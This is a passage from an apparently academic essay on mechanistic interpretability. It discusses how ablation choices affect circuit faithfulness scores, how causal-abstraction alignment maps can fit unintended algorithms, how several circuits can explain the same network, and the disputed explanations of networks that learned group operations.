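To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers have to decide how to remove the rest of the network. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices this involves, including what to replace an activation with, whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. They compared seven earlier projects and found that no two had made all the same choices.

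The indirect object circuit's score depends heavily on these choices. The original method gave it 87 per cent, but other combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0, where a negative score means that the circuit favours the wrong name. Ablating connections gave higher scores than ablating heads, and activations from other prompts gave lower scores than averages did. Miller and colleagues think the combination that best represents the original hypothesis is ablating connections at the specific positions where the circuit is supposed to work. Its median score was well over 100 per cent. A circuit that scores this high is presumably missing something that normally reduces the model's preference for the right name.

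A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the right name leads by 4 and 1 on two prompts in the network, and by 3 and 2 in the circuit. The average lead is 2.5 in both, so the circuit scores 100 per cent, even though its lead differs from the network's on both prompts. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt first, we get 75 and 200, which average 137.5. In the real data, scores varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent.

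Knowing the true circuit does not settle which ablation is best. Miller and colleagues looked at a small network that outputs the proportion of x's so far in a text. Its mechanism is known because researchers compiled the network from a program instead of training it. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Swapping in activations from another text changes nothing, because positions are the same in every text, so the connection looks unnecessary. But it looks essential when it is set to zero, because that destroys the position information. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology".

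This is the earlier problem of contrast in a new form. Swapping activations between texts reveals how the network distinguishes those texts, whereas setting them to zero reveals more of what it needs to work at all. Both results are consistent with the program, which does use position, so the difference between them doesn't show that the mechanism depends on which experiment we choose. An account that met the third condition would include the connection and the fact that it carries the same information every time.

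### Statistical tests of known circuits

A score of 87 per cent is hard to judge without a standard of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six published circuits against three strict standards:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should each beat the other on about half the prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the network's original performance.
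- Minimality: removing any connection should usually matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

Two of the circuits belonged to compiled networks, where the correct circuit was known. The others came from trained transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes a span of years with a later year.

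| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The induction and docstring circuits came from toy models, so model size may explain some of the difference. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no discrepancy, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

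Despite these failures, the indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

That seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head in their circuit mattered. The results may differ partly because the two teams used different tests. Wang and colleagues could disable other heads before testing one, while Shi and colleagues tested each connection with the rest of the circuit intact. The circuit {A, B} from the backup example would pass the first test but fail the second, because removing either part alone changes nothing. Some of the connections that look unnecessary may therefore be backups.

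### Networks trained to have small circuits

Circuits might be incomplete because ordinary networks spread each job over many weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict Python code with most weights set to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and zeroed the rest. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

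For each task, another program searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the error within a fixed limit. It held all other parts at their average activation over the training data, so a successful circuit was sufficient for the task. To test whether the circuit was also necessary, the researchers ablated only the circuit's parts, and performance collapsed. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary ("dense") models with a similar overall error.

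The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head or the residual stream. It works in two steps:

1. An early MLP block produces two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for any quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the signal for any quotation mark to find the opening mark, and copies the signal for its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

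Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It detects open brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, causing the network to close a long nested list with too few brackets. The full network made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a good faithfulness score because the researchers derived an unexpected failure from the explanation and then found it.

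Their choice of ablation also avoided one kind of omission. In a task about the type of a variable, the two prompts in each pair used the same variable name. Swapping activations within a pair would have left the name in place and missed the part of the circuit that copies it, whereas averages over the whole training data remove the name.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and at a fixed size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, using maps to translate between their activations. Changing the signal for quotation type in the sparse model shifted the dense model's answer in the expected direction,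 though they call these results preliminary.

Gao and colleagues concede that even their circuits do not fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. Replacing activations with averages is an easier test than replacing them with activations from random inputs, and parts that supposedly represent the same thing are not always interchangeable. In a February 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher on the Anthropic Fellows Program replicated their main results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits do not match the model's "true computations". If that is right, sparse training makes circuits easier to read without guaranteeing that they are complete. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models at five levels of sparsity to measure how sparsity affects what researchers conclude about circuits.

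### What a perfect score would leave unsaid

If we take a whole network as the circuit, it passes the tests of faithfulness and circuit completeness because we are comparing it with itself. Requiring minimality may rule this out, but a minimal circuit can still list the parts without explaining them. For example, Wang and colleagues could identify the S-inhibition heads as necessary without understanding why those heads attend where they do. Several different circuits may also pass the same tests.

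A circuit could match the full model's logit difference exactly and still get most of the output wrong. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", whether their probabilities are 49 and 1.4 per cent or 3.5 and 0.1 per cent. In the second case, the model would almost certainly produce another word.

Matching the whole output is not enough either, because a different computation can give the same results. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy model with a known mechanism. Researchers train cross-layer transcoders to imitate a model's MLP blocks, then use them to trace circuits. In the toy model, the transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. The resulting circuit gave the right output but did not match the steps the model used. Causal scrubbing is better suited to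 finding such errors, provided researchers have stated what the intermediate steps represent.

The tests also do not cover inputs outside the chosen range. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated "Mary", so both names occurred twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, against 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They had predicted this difficulty from their circuit, which is a point in its favour. But on these prompts the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the original analysis did not cover.

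A circuit's largest omission may be what its parts do outside it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models, but that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. The circuit for closing strings uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues may have explained completely how the model closes a string, but a full explanation of those four components would also have to cover the other 32 connections.

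## When a network really computes an algorithm

Gao and colleagues explained how their sparse model closes a string by listing its parts and saying what the signals stand for, namely "a quotation mark" and its type. The fourth condition for a terminal explanation is that the interpreter must not read such a description into the network, as people do with a thermostat when they say it "wants" warmth. To test whether a network computes a particular algorithm, researchers often check for causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions.

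### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers in two steps. It computes a hidden value h = a + b and then outputs h + c. Its outputs alone can't show whether it adds the first two numbers first or the last two, because both orders give the same total. An interchange intervention can. It copies an internal value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base):

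1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), h is 3 and the output is 6.
2. On the source input (4, 5, 7), h is 9.
3. The experimenter runs the base input again with h set to 9. The output is 9 + 3 = 12.

A "left-first" algorithm adds a and b before c. If its first sum corresponds to h, the same swap gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12, which matches the network's output. A "right-first" algorithm adds b and c before a. If that sum corresponds to h, the swap gives 1 + (5 + 7) = 13, which doesn't match, so h does not stand for b + c.

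The result of a single swap can match more than one algorithm. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, the network still gives 12, but the right-first algorithm also predicts 1 + 11 = 12. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. If there are only two possible answers, guessing scores about 50 per cent.

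The rule that h stands for a + b is an alignment map, which says which internal values of a network stand for which variables of an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the general requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The function $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The equation requires that, for every such intervention, translating the network's result gives the result of the matching intervention on the algorithm.

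### Maps that researchers train

The simplest maps assign a group of neurons to each variable. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, where the task is to decide whether the first two have the same relation (same or different) as the last two. In their hand-built network, one neuron computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both turn negative results into zero. Inputs of 3 and 5 give activations of 0 and 2, while inputs of 4 and 4 give 0 and 0. This pair of neurons represents the variable "the first two are the same", which is true when their activations are equal.

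Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Researchers who trained a network on this task could not find groups of neurons that matched the variables, but they found a match after rotating the axes of a hidden layer. They used a method called distributed alignment search, which trains the map itself:

1. A reversible function $\phi$ converts a layer's activations into an equally long list of new coordinates.
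2. The experimenter replaces some of these coordinates with their values from the source run.
3. The inverse of $\phi$ converts the result back into activations, and the network continues from there.
4. Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the network's answers match the algorithm's predictions as often as possible.

The fourth step is the worrying one, because it searches for whatever map makes the interpreter's description fit. Suppose, for example, that the adding network's hidden layer also holds a spare copy of a that nothing later uses, so that the layer contains a, h and c. Let the right-first algorithm's variable b + c correspond to h + c − a, and keep a and c as the other two coordinates. On the source input (4, 5, 7), h + c − a is 9 + 7 − 4 = 12. The experimenter puts 12 into the base run, where a is 1 and c is 3. Converting back gives h = 12 + 1 − 3 = 10, and the network outputs 10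 + 3 = 13.

That is the right-first prediction, and the same map works for every other pair of inputs. Yet the network still adds a and b first. The map uses the spare copy of a, which the network ignores, to compute the value of h that gives the right-first answer. It only adds and subtracts, so it is linear. A pure rotation could not make the right-first algorithm fit perfectly here, so the verdict can depend even on which kind of linear map is allowed.

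Something similar may happen in real networks. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned in 2024 of "interpretability illusions", in which changing a combination of activations alters the output through a parallel pathway rather than through the feature under study. Other researchers replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method.

### The triviality argument

Philosophers met this problem before anyone applied it to trained networks. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

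1. A system implements a computation if some mapping pairs its physical states with the computation's states, so that it passes through them in the right order.
2. Almost any physical system, such as a rock, passes through a series of different states.
3. The mapping may pair any physical state with any computational state.
4. So for almost any computation, there is a mapping on which the rock implements it.

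A traffic light's controller goes from red to green to amber and back to red. A rock in the morning sun warms from 15.1 to 15.2, 15.3 and then 15.4 °C over successive minutes. If we pair 15.1 and 15.4 °C with red, 15.2 °C with green and 15.3 °C with amber, the rock has "run" the controller's program.

Most critics reject the first premise. A controller, unlike the list of temperatures, also determines what would happen if a pedestrian pressed the button. David Chalmers proposed in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it has separate parts whose causal relations mirror those between the computation's parts. The rock fails this test. Causal abstraction takes a similar approach, since an interchange intervention checks what would happen in situations that don't arise by themselves.

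However, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that causal requirements are not enough if the alignment map can be anything. They make five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This holds for texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
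3. In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

So for any algorithm that solves the same task, some map makes the network match that algorithm under every interchange intervention. An adding network still can't match a sorting algorithm, because their outputs differ. But it can match both left-first and right-first addition under suitable maps, so a match doesn't show which one the network uses, and researchers want to detect that kind of difference.

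The proof shows how to build such a map. By the second assumption, a layer's activations identify the input, and the map can encode this information in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then determines the value of the variable it is meant to represent. A swap mixes coordinates from different inputs, which produces combinations that never occur in a normal run. The map can send each of these combinations to any unused activations, so it sends them to ones that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map is in effect an enormous lookup table that carries out the algorithm's computation.

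The plain adding network, without the spare copy of a, shows why the second assumption matters. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) both give h = 3 and c = 3, although b + c is 5 in one case and 4 in the other. No map can recover b + c from that layer, so no map can match the network to the right-first algorithm. Lost information is less likely to rule out an algorithm in a transformer, because Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. The third assumption is less certain to hold, because some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the top score, though this seems rare in practice.

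### Matching untrained networks

The theorem shows that a map exists but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, since it needs perfect knowledge of the network and of every swap. They therefore tested whether training can find maps that work on new examples. They compared three types of map: a map that leaves the neurons as they are, linear maps that rotate or reflect the axes, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks.

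On the task of comparing two pairs, non-linear maps gave close to perfect accuracy in every layer of the network, while linear maps gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones. From the linear results alone, a researcher might have concluded that the network represents the two comparisons early and then transforms them. The most complex maps even scored above 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

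For one algorithm, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent with every type of map. This algorithm stores the whole first input and does all the comparing in a single later step. Geiger and colleagues take the difficulty of learning such maps as a sign of how contrived they are. But the other algorithms did not present this difficulty, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small for this one.

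They then tested four models from the Pythia family of language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as the one about Mary, John and the drink. Their algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second, and it answers with the other name. Non-linear maps aligned this algorithm with untrained models of all four sizes with perfect accuracy. The maps also aligned it, less accurately, with fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

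These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. If a model can pick the right name only with the help of a map, the map must supply much of what the model is missing. The 410-million-weight model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet a large non-linear map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's.

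The maps were trained on a million swaps, and the new test sentences reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps did fairly well. The success with untrained models therefore seems to depend on familiar names, while the alignment with the trained model captures something more general.

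Another experiment used networks trained to use a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of inputs, and the answer is yes if the first and second pairs both match or the second and third both do. One algorithm checks each of those two combinations and then checks whether either holds. Another checks whether the second pair matches and whether at least one of the others does, then requires both. The researchers trained one network to use the first algorithm and another to use the second. In the layer where they had placed the variables, linear maps scored perfectly for the algorithm the network was trained to use, but the score for the other algorithm was only about 75 per cent in the first network and 65 per cent in the second. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

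This is good evidence that simple maps can tell rival algorithms apart and that complex ones may not. But it doesn't show that linear maps are right for ordinary networks, because the researchers had trained these networks to hold the variables in chosen neurons, which made the variables easy to find with a simple map.

### What could justify a limit on the map

The obvious reply to the triviality argument is to allow only linear maps. One reason is that a later layer starts by taking weighted sums of activations, so it can pick up linearly encoded information in a single step. Information that takes a complicated calculation to extract may be present in the activations but unavailable to the rest of the network. Linear maps have also worked well in studies of arithmetic, factual recall and other tasks. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model encodes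 a causal variable non-linearly.

That record exists partly because most of the studies assumed linearity from the start. There are exceptions in smaller networks. Some recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) learn to repeat a list of symbols by using a direction for each symbol and a different order of magnitude for each position. If the same symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along one line, so no rotation separates them. Linear maps can also supply some of the answer, as the spare copy of *a* showed. Sutter and colleagues found that these maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

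Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule, but they recommend linear maps to people who have reason to think the features are linear. They expect everyone else to face a trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity. They are tempted to favour the linear hypothesis because linear maps followed the 410-million-weight model's progress, but they admit they can't justify this intuition formally.

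Geiger and colleagues accept more of the triviality argument. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps if some map in that class redescribes the network's state in new variables, and grouping those variables and ignoring details gives the algorithm. They accept that if the class has no limits, a network implements every algorithm that meets the theorem's conditions. They object only that some of these claims are not good explanations.

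They defend this permissive notion because an experimenter can use any such map to work out what to change in the network to get each result that the algorithm predicts. They find it hard to see what more we could demand from an explanation of one fixed behaviour of one network at one time.

Suppose we set the adding network's spare copy of a to zero in every run. All the sums stay the same, and the left-first alignment still works. But the right-first map now predicts badly. The swap from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) gives 16, not the predicted 13. No new map could repair this, because h and c don't determine b + c. So the right-first description depended on the spare copy, which makes no difference to how the network adds. That is a reason to reject the description even if nobody cares about any other behaviour, and it comes from the network rather than the interpreter's purposes. This test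 won't catch every bad map, because a map can also misuse information that the network does need.

Geiger and colleagues look to generalisation to decide whether a network really computes an algorithm. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If we explain this by saying that the child checks each pair for sameness and compares the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. If the child fails, we were wrong to credit them with a general idea of sameness. For networks, this means that the map has to use parts and encodings that also handle new inputs. They cite a study in which variables located by linear maps helped predict whether models would handle changes to a task. One task was to say whether a price lay between two numbers, and one change was to give prices in Turkish lira.

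The experiment with new names supports this reply because it separated trained from untrained models where the ordinary test had not. Still, a map that works for new names may not work for new sentence patterns, and someone has to decide which changes matter. Geiger and colleagues say that good explanations suit the goals and limitations of the people who use them, and that the right restrictions on maps may differ between tasks and between brains and machines.

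A related problem arises when a network matches an algorithm on every input except one, where it gives the wrong answer. We could say that the network misrepresents that input, or we could write the exception into the algorithm and get a perfect match. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we can call the answer a mistake only if we prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits less well. They suggest two possible reasons to prefer it: the simpler algorithm may predict more, or a larger system may treat the answer as an error and correct it. Either would be a fact about the world. Without such a fact, whether the network made a mistake depends only on which algorithm we use to describe it.

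### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Interpreters may read a description into a network, and one precaution is to work without a description. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without specifying how they work. They regard a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it.

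Their method makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then tests whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an interpretation. To check the method, Sun and Toneva hard-coded transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six designs sorted the list, and the other two counted duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's score averaged 0.43 between different sorting designs but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs, and it was high for networks that shared a design.

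This is encouraging because the method recovered a difference that the researchers had built in. But it measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one network's activations into the other's, so it too relies on a class of maps. Sun and Toneva also tie an interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that omitting it leads to absurd conclusions about which interpretations are equivalent.

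### Whether the result can be terminal

"This network adds a and b first, if we allow only rotations" is a relative explanation as it stands. Its truth may depend on the condition, and another researcher could choose a different one. If the interpreter allows only rotations just because that makes one algorithm clearly fit best, part of the answer comes from the interpreter rather than the network.

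The limit on maps could also come from what we discover about the network. In the adding network, we can see that the network computes a + b, that the output depends on this sum and on c, and that nothing uses the spare copy of a. From these facts we can work out which maps to trust, so we know that the left-first algorithm is right without having to choose a class of maps. Likewise, if experiments established what the later layers of a language model respond to, and showed that a map used only that, the dependence on a class of maps would be harmless. Chemists also rely on assumptions about their instruments that they can test separately.

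A result that depends on a class of maps can be terminal only if there is independent evidence that the class reflects how the network uses its activations. Tests on unfamiliar inputs, comparisons with untrained networks and the removal of idle parts can provide some of this evidence. High accuracy can't, because untrained networks can also reach it. For language models, the case for linear maps is reasonable but incomplete, so claims that a model computes a particular algorithm remain relative to the chosen class for now. Even a well-founded class might contain maps for two different algorithms, and both descriptions would then fit the network equally well.

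## When several explanations fit the same network

The fifth condition for a terminal explanation is that no rival fits equally well. It leads to a general argument about current methods:

1. A terminal explanation leaves no incompatible rival that fits equally well.
2. Several incompatible explanations of the same network can meet the criteria that researchers now use.
3. So an explanation that meets these criteria is not terminal for that reason alone.

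The argument turns on identifiability, the property that the evidence and the criteria together single out one explanation. If an apple and a pear weigh 300 grams together, we can't identify the weight of the apple, because 140 and 160 grams fit as well as 150 and 150. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give the statistical definition:

$$\theta \neq \theta' \;\Rightarrow\; P_\theta \neq P_{\theta'}$$

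Here $\theta$ stands for the unknowns (the two weights) and $P_\theta$ for the observations they would lead to. The unknowns are identifiable if different values of $\theta$ always lead to different observations. The two weights are not identifiable if we can only weigh the fruit together, but they are if we can also weigh the apple alone. Méloux and colleagues add that identifiability is only an analogy in interpretability, because nobody has yet set up the field's questions as statistical problems of this form.

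The first premise is plausible for rival explanations that no experiment could separate, but much less plausible for rivals that have merely passed the same few tests. Experimenters can in principle record every activation in a network under every intervention. If two explanations agreed on all of that, it is hard to see what fact about the network could make one true and the other false. But if they have only passed the same few tests, one could still be true and the other false, just as a detective can name the right culprit while the clues still point to two people.

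### Every explanation of a small network

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from an earlier 2025 study led by Maxime Méloux. His team trained networks on logic tasks, keeping the networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. They tried both of the usual search strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute. The other is to start from an algorithm and look for a place in the network that matches it under interchange interventions.

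Neither strategy led to a single explanation. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms aligned with the same network.

Some of these alternatives may be more similar than they look. For example, a network can compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1, with two hidden neurons. The first fires if at least one input is 1, and the second fires only if both are. The output neuron fires if the first is on and the second is off. If we read firing as "true" for every neuron, the hidden neurons compute OR and AND. If we instead read firing as "false" for the second neuron, it computes NAND ("not both"), and the output neuron computes AND. The two descriptions use different logic gates for the same firing patterns.

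A competing explanation is that the network checks "a but not b" and "b but not a" separately. The activations are enough to reject this, because the hidden neurons respond identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no later part of the network could make the two checks.

Other rivals pass stricter tests. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a network with three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad u_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = u_1 - u_2 + u_3$$

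For inputs between 0 and 1, all three units and the output equal $x$. Removing any one unit changes the output, but the right pair can be removed together without changing it. The paper uses this to prove that some circuit-finding algorithms can stop before they reach a minimal circuit.

The network also contains two circuits that share no units, because unit 1 alone gives the right output and so does unit 3 alone. Each circuit passes the tests of faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality. For example, if we remove unit 1 from both the circuit {1} and the network, both output 0. The same happens with unit 3 and the circuit {3}.

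Still, we fully understand this network. On positive inputs, it adds $x$, subtracts it and adds it again, and there is no fact about which of the two additions the subtraction cancels. A complete explanation would list all three units. Negative inputs also distinguish circuit {1} from circuit {3}. At −1, units 1 and 2 output 0 and unit 3 outputs −1, so only {3} still matches the network.

### Trying to break a tie

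In 2026, experimenters repeated the exhaustive search on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons each that had learned XOR. Several sets of neurons gave the right answer for all four inputs on their own, and many were not subsets of one another. Each set also worked with several choices of connections. Simplicity could not single out one circuit, because some had the same number of connections but were wired differently.

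The experimenters then put the leading candidates through harder tests:

- **Unusual inputs.** They added noise and tried inputs such as (0, 10). This did not clearly separate the top two candidates.
- **Changes inside the circuit.** One candidate followed the full network slightly better when they changed shared neurons by normal amounts. Extreme changes were uninformative because most candidates passed.
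- **Changes outside the circuit.** Normal changes had little effect, but extreme ones altered the network's behaviour in ways that neither candidate matched.
- **Swaps.** They exchanged activations between two inputs, either for the whole circuit or for everything else. One set of neurons now came out ahead, but all the choices of connections within it still tied.

So part of the tie came from weak tests, and better tests removed that part. The rest is harder to judge. The network may contain everything that both candidates mention, as with units 1 and 3, or a further experiment may separate the candidates.

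Training also affected the results. When the experimenters trained the same type of network without noise, one candidate handled noisy inputs better and another handled unusual ones better. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* varied such conditions more systematically on logic tasks. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, and methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with uniqueness. If the same holds at scale, language models have too many equivalent circuits for anyone to list.

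### Two explanations or two mechanisms

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines a model as having "strong" non-uniqueness if two of its circuits are both faithful, within some tolerance, and share few connections. The circuits {1} and {3} are an extreme case. But descriptions of two such circuits in a language model need not conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a study of Meta's Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer token at the same time while the model reasoned step by step. Each of them can be correctly described as writing the answer. These descriptions would conflict only if they were strengthened to say that each circuit writes it alone.

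Méloux and colleagues call a behaviour overdetermined if several mechanisms are each sufficient to produce it, as when a picture hangs from two nails that could each hold it. They call an explanation underspecified if the evidence fits several different explanations equally well. They hold that both make explanations non-identifiable. However, only underspecification is an obstacle to a terminal explanation, because overdetermination is a fact about the network that the explanation can include by describing each sufficient mechanism.

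There are reasons to expect overdetermination to be common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a 2026 result that training on data with a certain hierarchical structure tends to spread predictive power over several components, so that others can compensate if one fails. The indirect object circuit, with its backup heads, is a familiar example. A researcher who stops at the first faithful circuit in such a network has probably found only one of several that can produce the behavior.

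### Explanations of random networks

The dead salmon in the title of Méloux and colleagues' paper comes from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put the fish in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In standard analyses, activity in some brain regions appeared to predict the emotional situations, because the analyses had not corrected for the number of tests. With a 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 apparent findings.

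Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a version of BERT, Google's language model, with random weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. Several of the main directions of variation in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences with some success.

Unlike the salmon's emotions, the information about sentiment may really have been there. Even a network with random weights preserves a good deal of information about its input words, and a word like "awful" suggests a bad review. But because this network had learned nothing from training, it would be a mistake to conclude that it had learned to represent sentiment or that it used the information.

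The obvious control is to apply the same method to copies of the network with random weights, and to count only results that exceed those from the random copies. Méloux and colleagues found that, for probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call this control "a very low bar", and it does not help choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network and both fail on random ones.

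They also think the comparison with the salmon study understates interpretability's problem. A standard correction for multiple tests fixed the salmon study. But if several explanations fit a network equally well, more data of the same type won't help, and the choice between them may depend on details of the method that nobody has justified.

### The dispute over group operations

One such disagreement, which ended better than most, was about networks that had learned group operations. In mathematics, a group is a set of actions that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand or the rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements of five objects, and doing one after another always has the same result as a single rearrangement. Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two rearrangements and return the combined one.

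Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the networks by matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. Such an assignment is called a representation. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the inputs $a$ and $b$.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for $ab$.
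3. For each possible answer $c$, combine $ab$ with the reverse of $c$ and add up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. If $c$ is right, the two cancel and the sum is as large as it can be.

Modular addition is a special case. On a clock face, the matrices are rotations, and the diagonal entries of a rotation by $\theta$ add up to $2\cos\theta$. For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, leaves an angle of zero and scores 2. The answer 3 is 30 degrees off and scores 1.73, and the answer 8 is half a turn off and scores −2.

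The evidence was strong by the field's standards. In the main network for five objects, two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits. Test error fell by 70 per cent when Chughtai and colleagues used only this part of the logits, so the rest seems to have been mostly noise. The same two representations accounted for almost all of the variation in the network's input and output weights.

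In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied the same task and architecture and argued for a different algorithm, "coset concentration". The cosets it uses group the rearrangements by what they do to some of the objects. For example, 24 of the 120 rearrangements move the object in position 5 to position 1, another 24 move it to position 2, and so on. If one rearrangement moves the object in position 5 to position 3, and the next moves whatever is in position 3 to position 1, the combined rearrangement moves the object from 5 to 1, which narrows the answer to 24 of the 120 possibilities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, call the two proposed mechanisms mutually inconsistent, although each explanation had looked valid.

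Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. In the hidden layer, each neuron deals with one ordered pair of vectors, $b$ and $b'$. For inputs $x$ and $y$, the score of a possible answer $z$ is, up to scaling,

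$$\text{score}(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} (b\cdot Rb')\;\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot b - a\cdot b')$$

Here $a$ is a fixed direction, and $R$ is the matrix for $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which leaves every vector in place if $z$ is right.

Permutations of three objects give a smaller example. The three vectors point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −½ with either of the others. Suppose their dot products with $a$ are 1, 0 and −1. The ReLU term is then nonzero for only three pairs of different vectors, which get weights of 1, 2 and 1.

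- If $z$ is right, $R$ moves nothing. All three products are −½, and the score is −(1 + 2 + 1) × (−½) = 2.
- If $z$ is wrong, $R$ moves at least one vector onto another, so that some of the products become 1. Two of the five wrong answers score 0.5, and the other three score −1.

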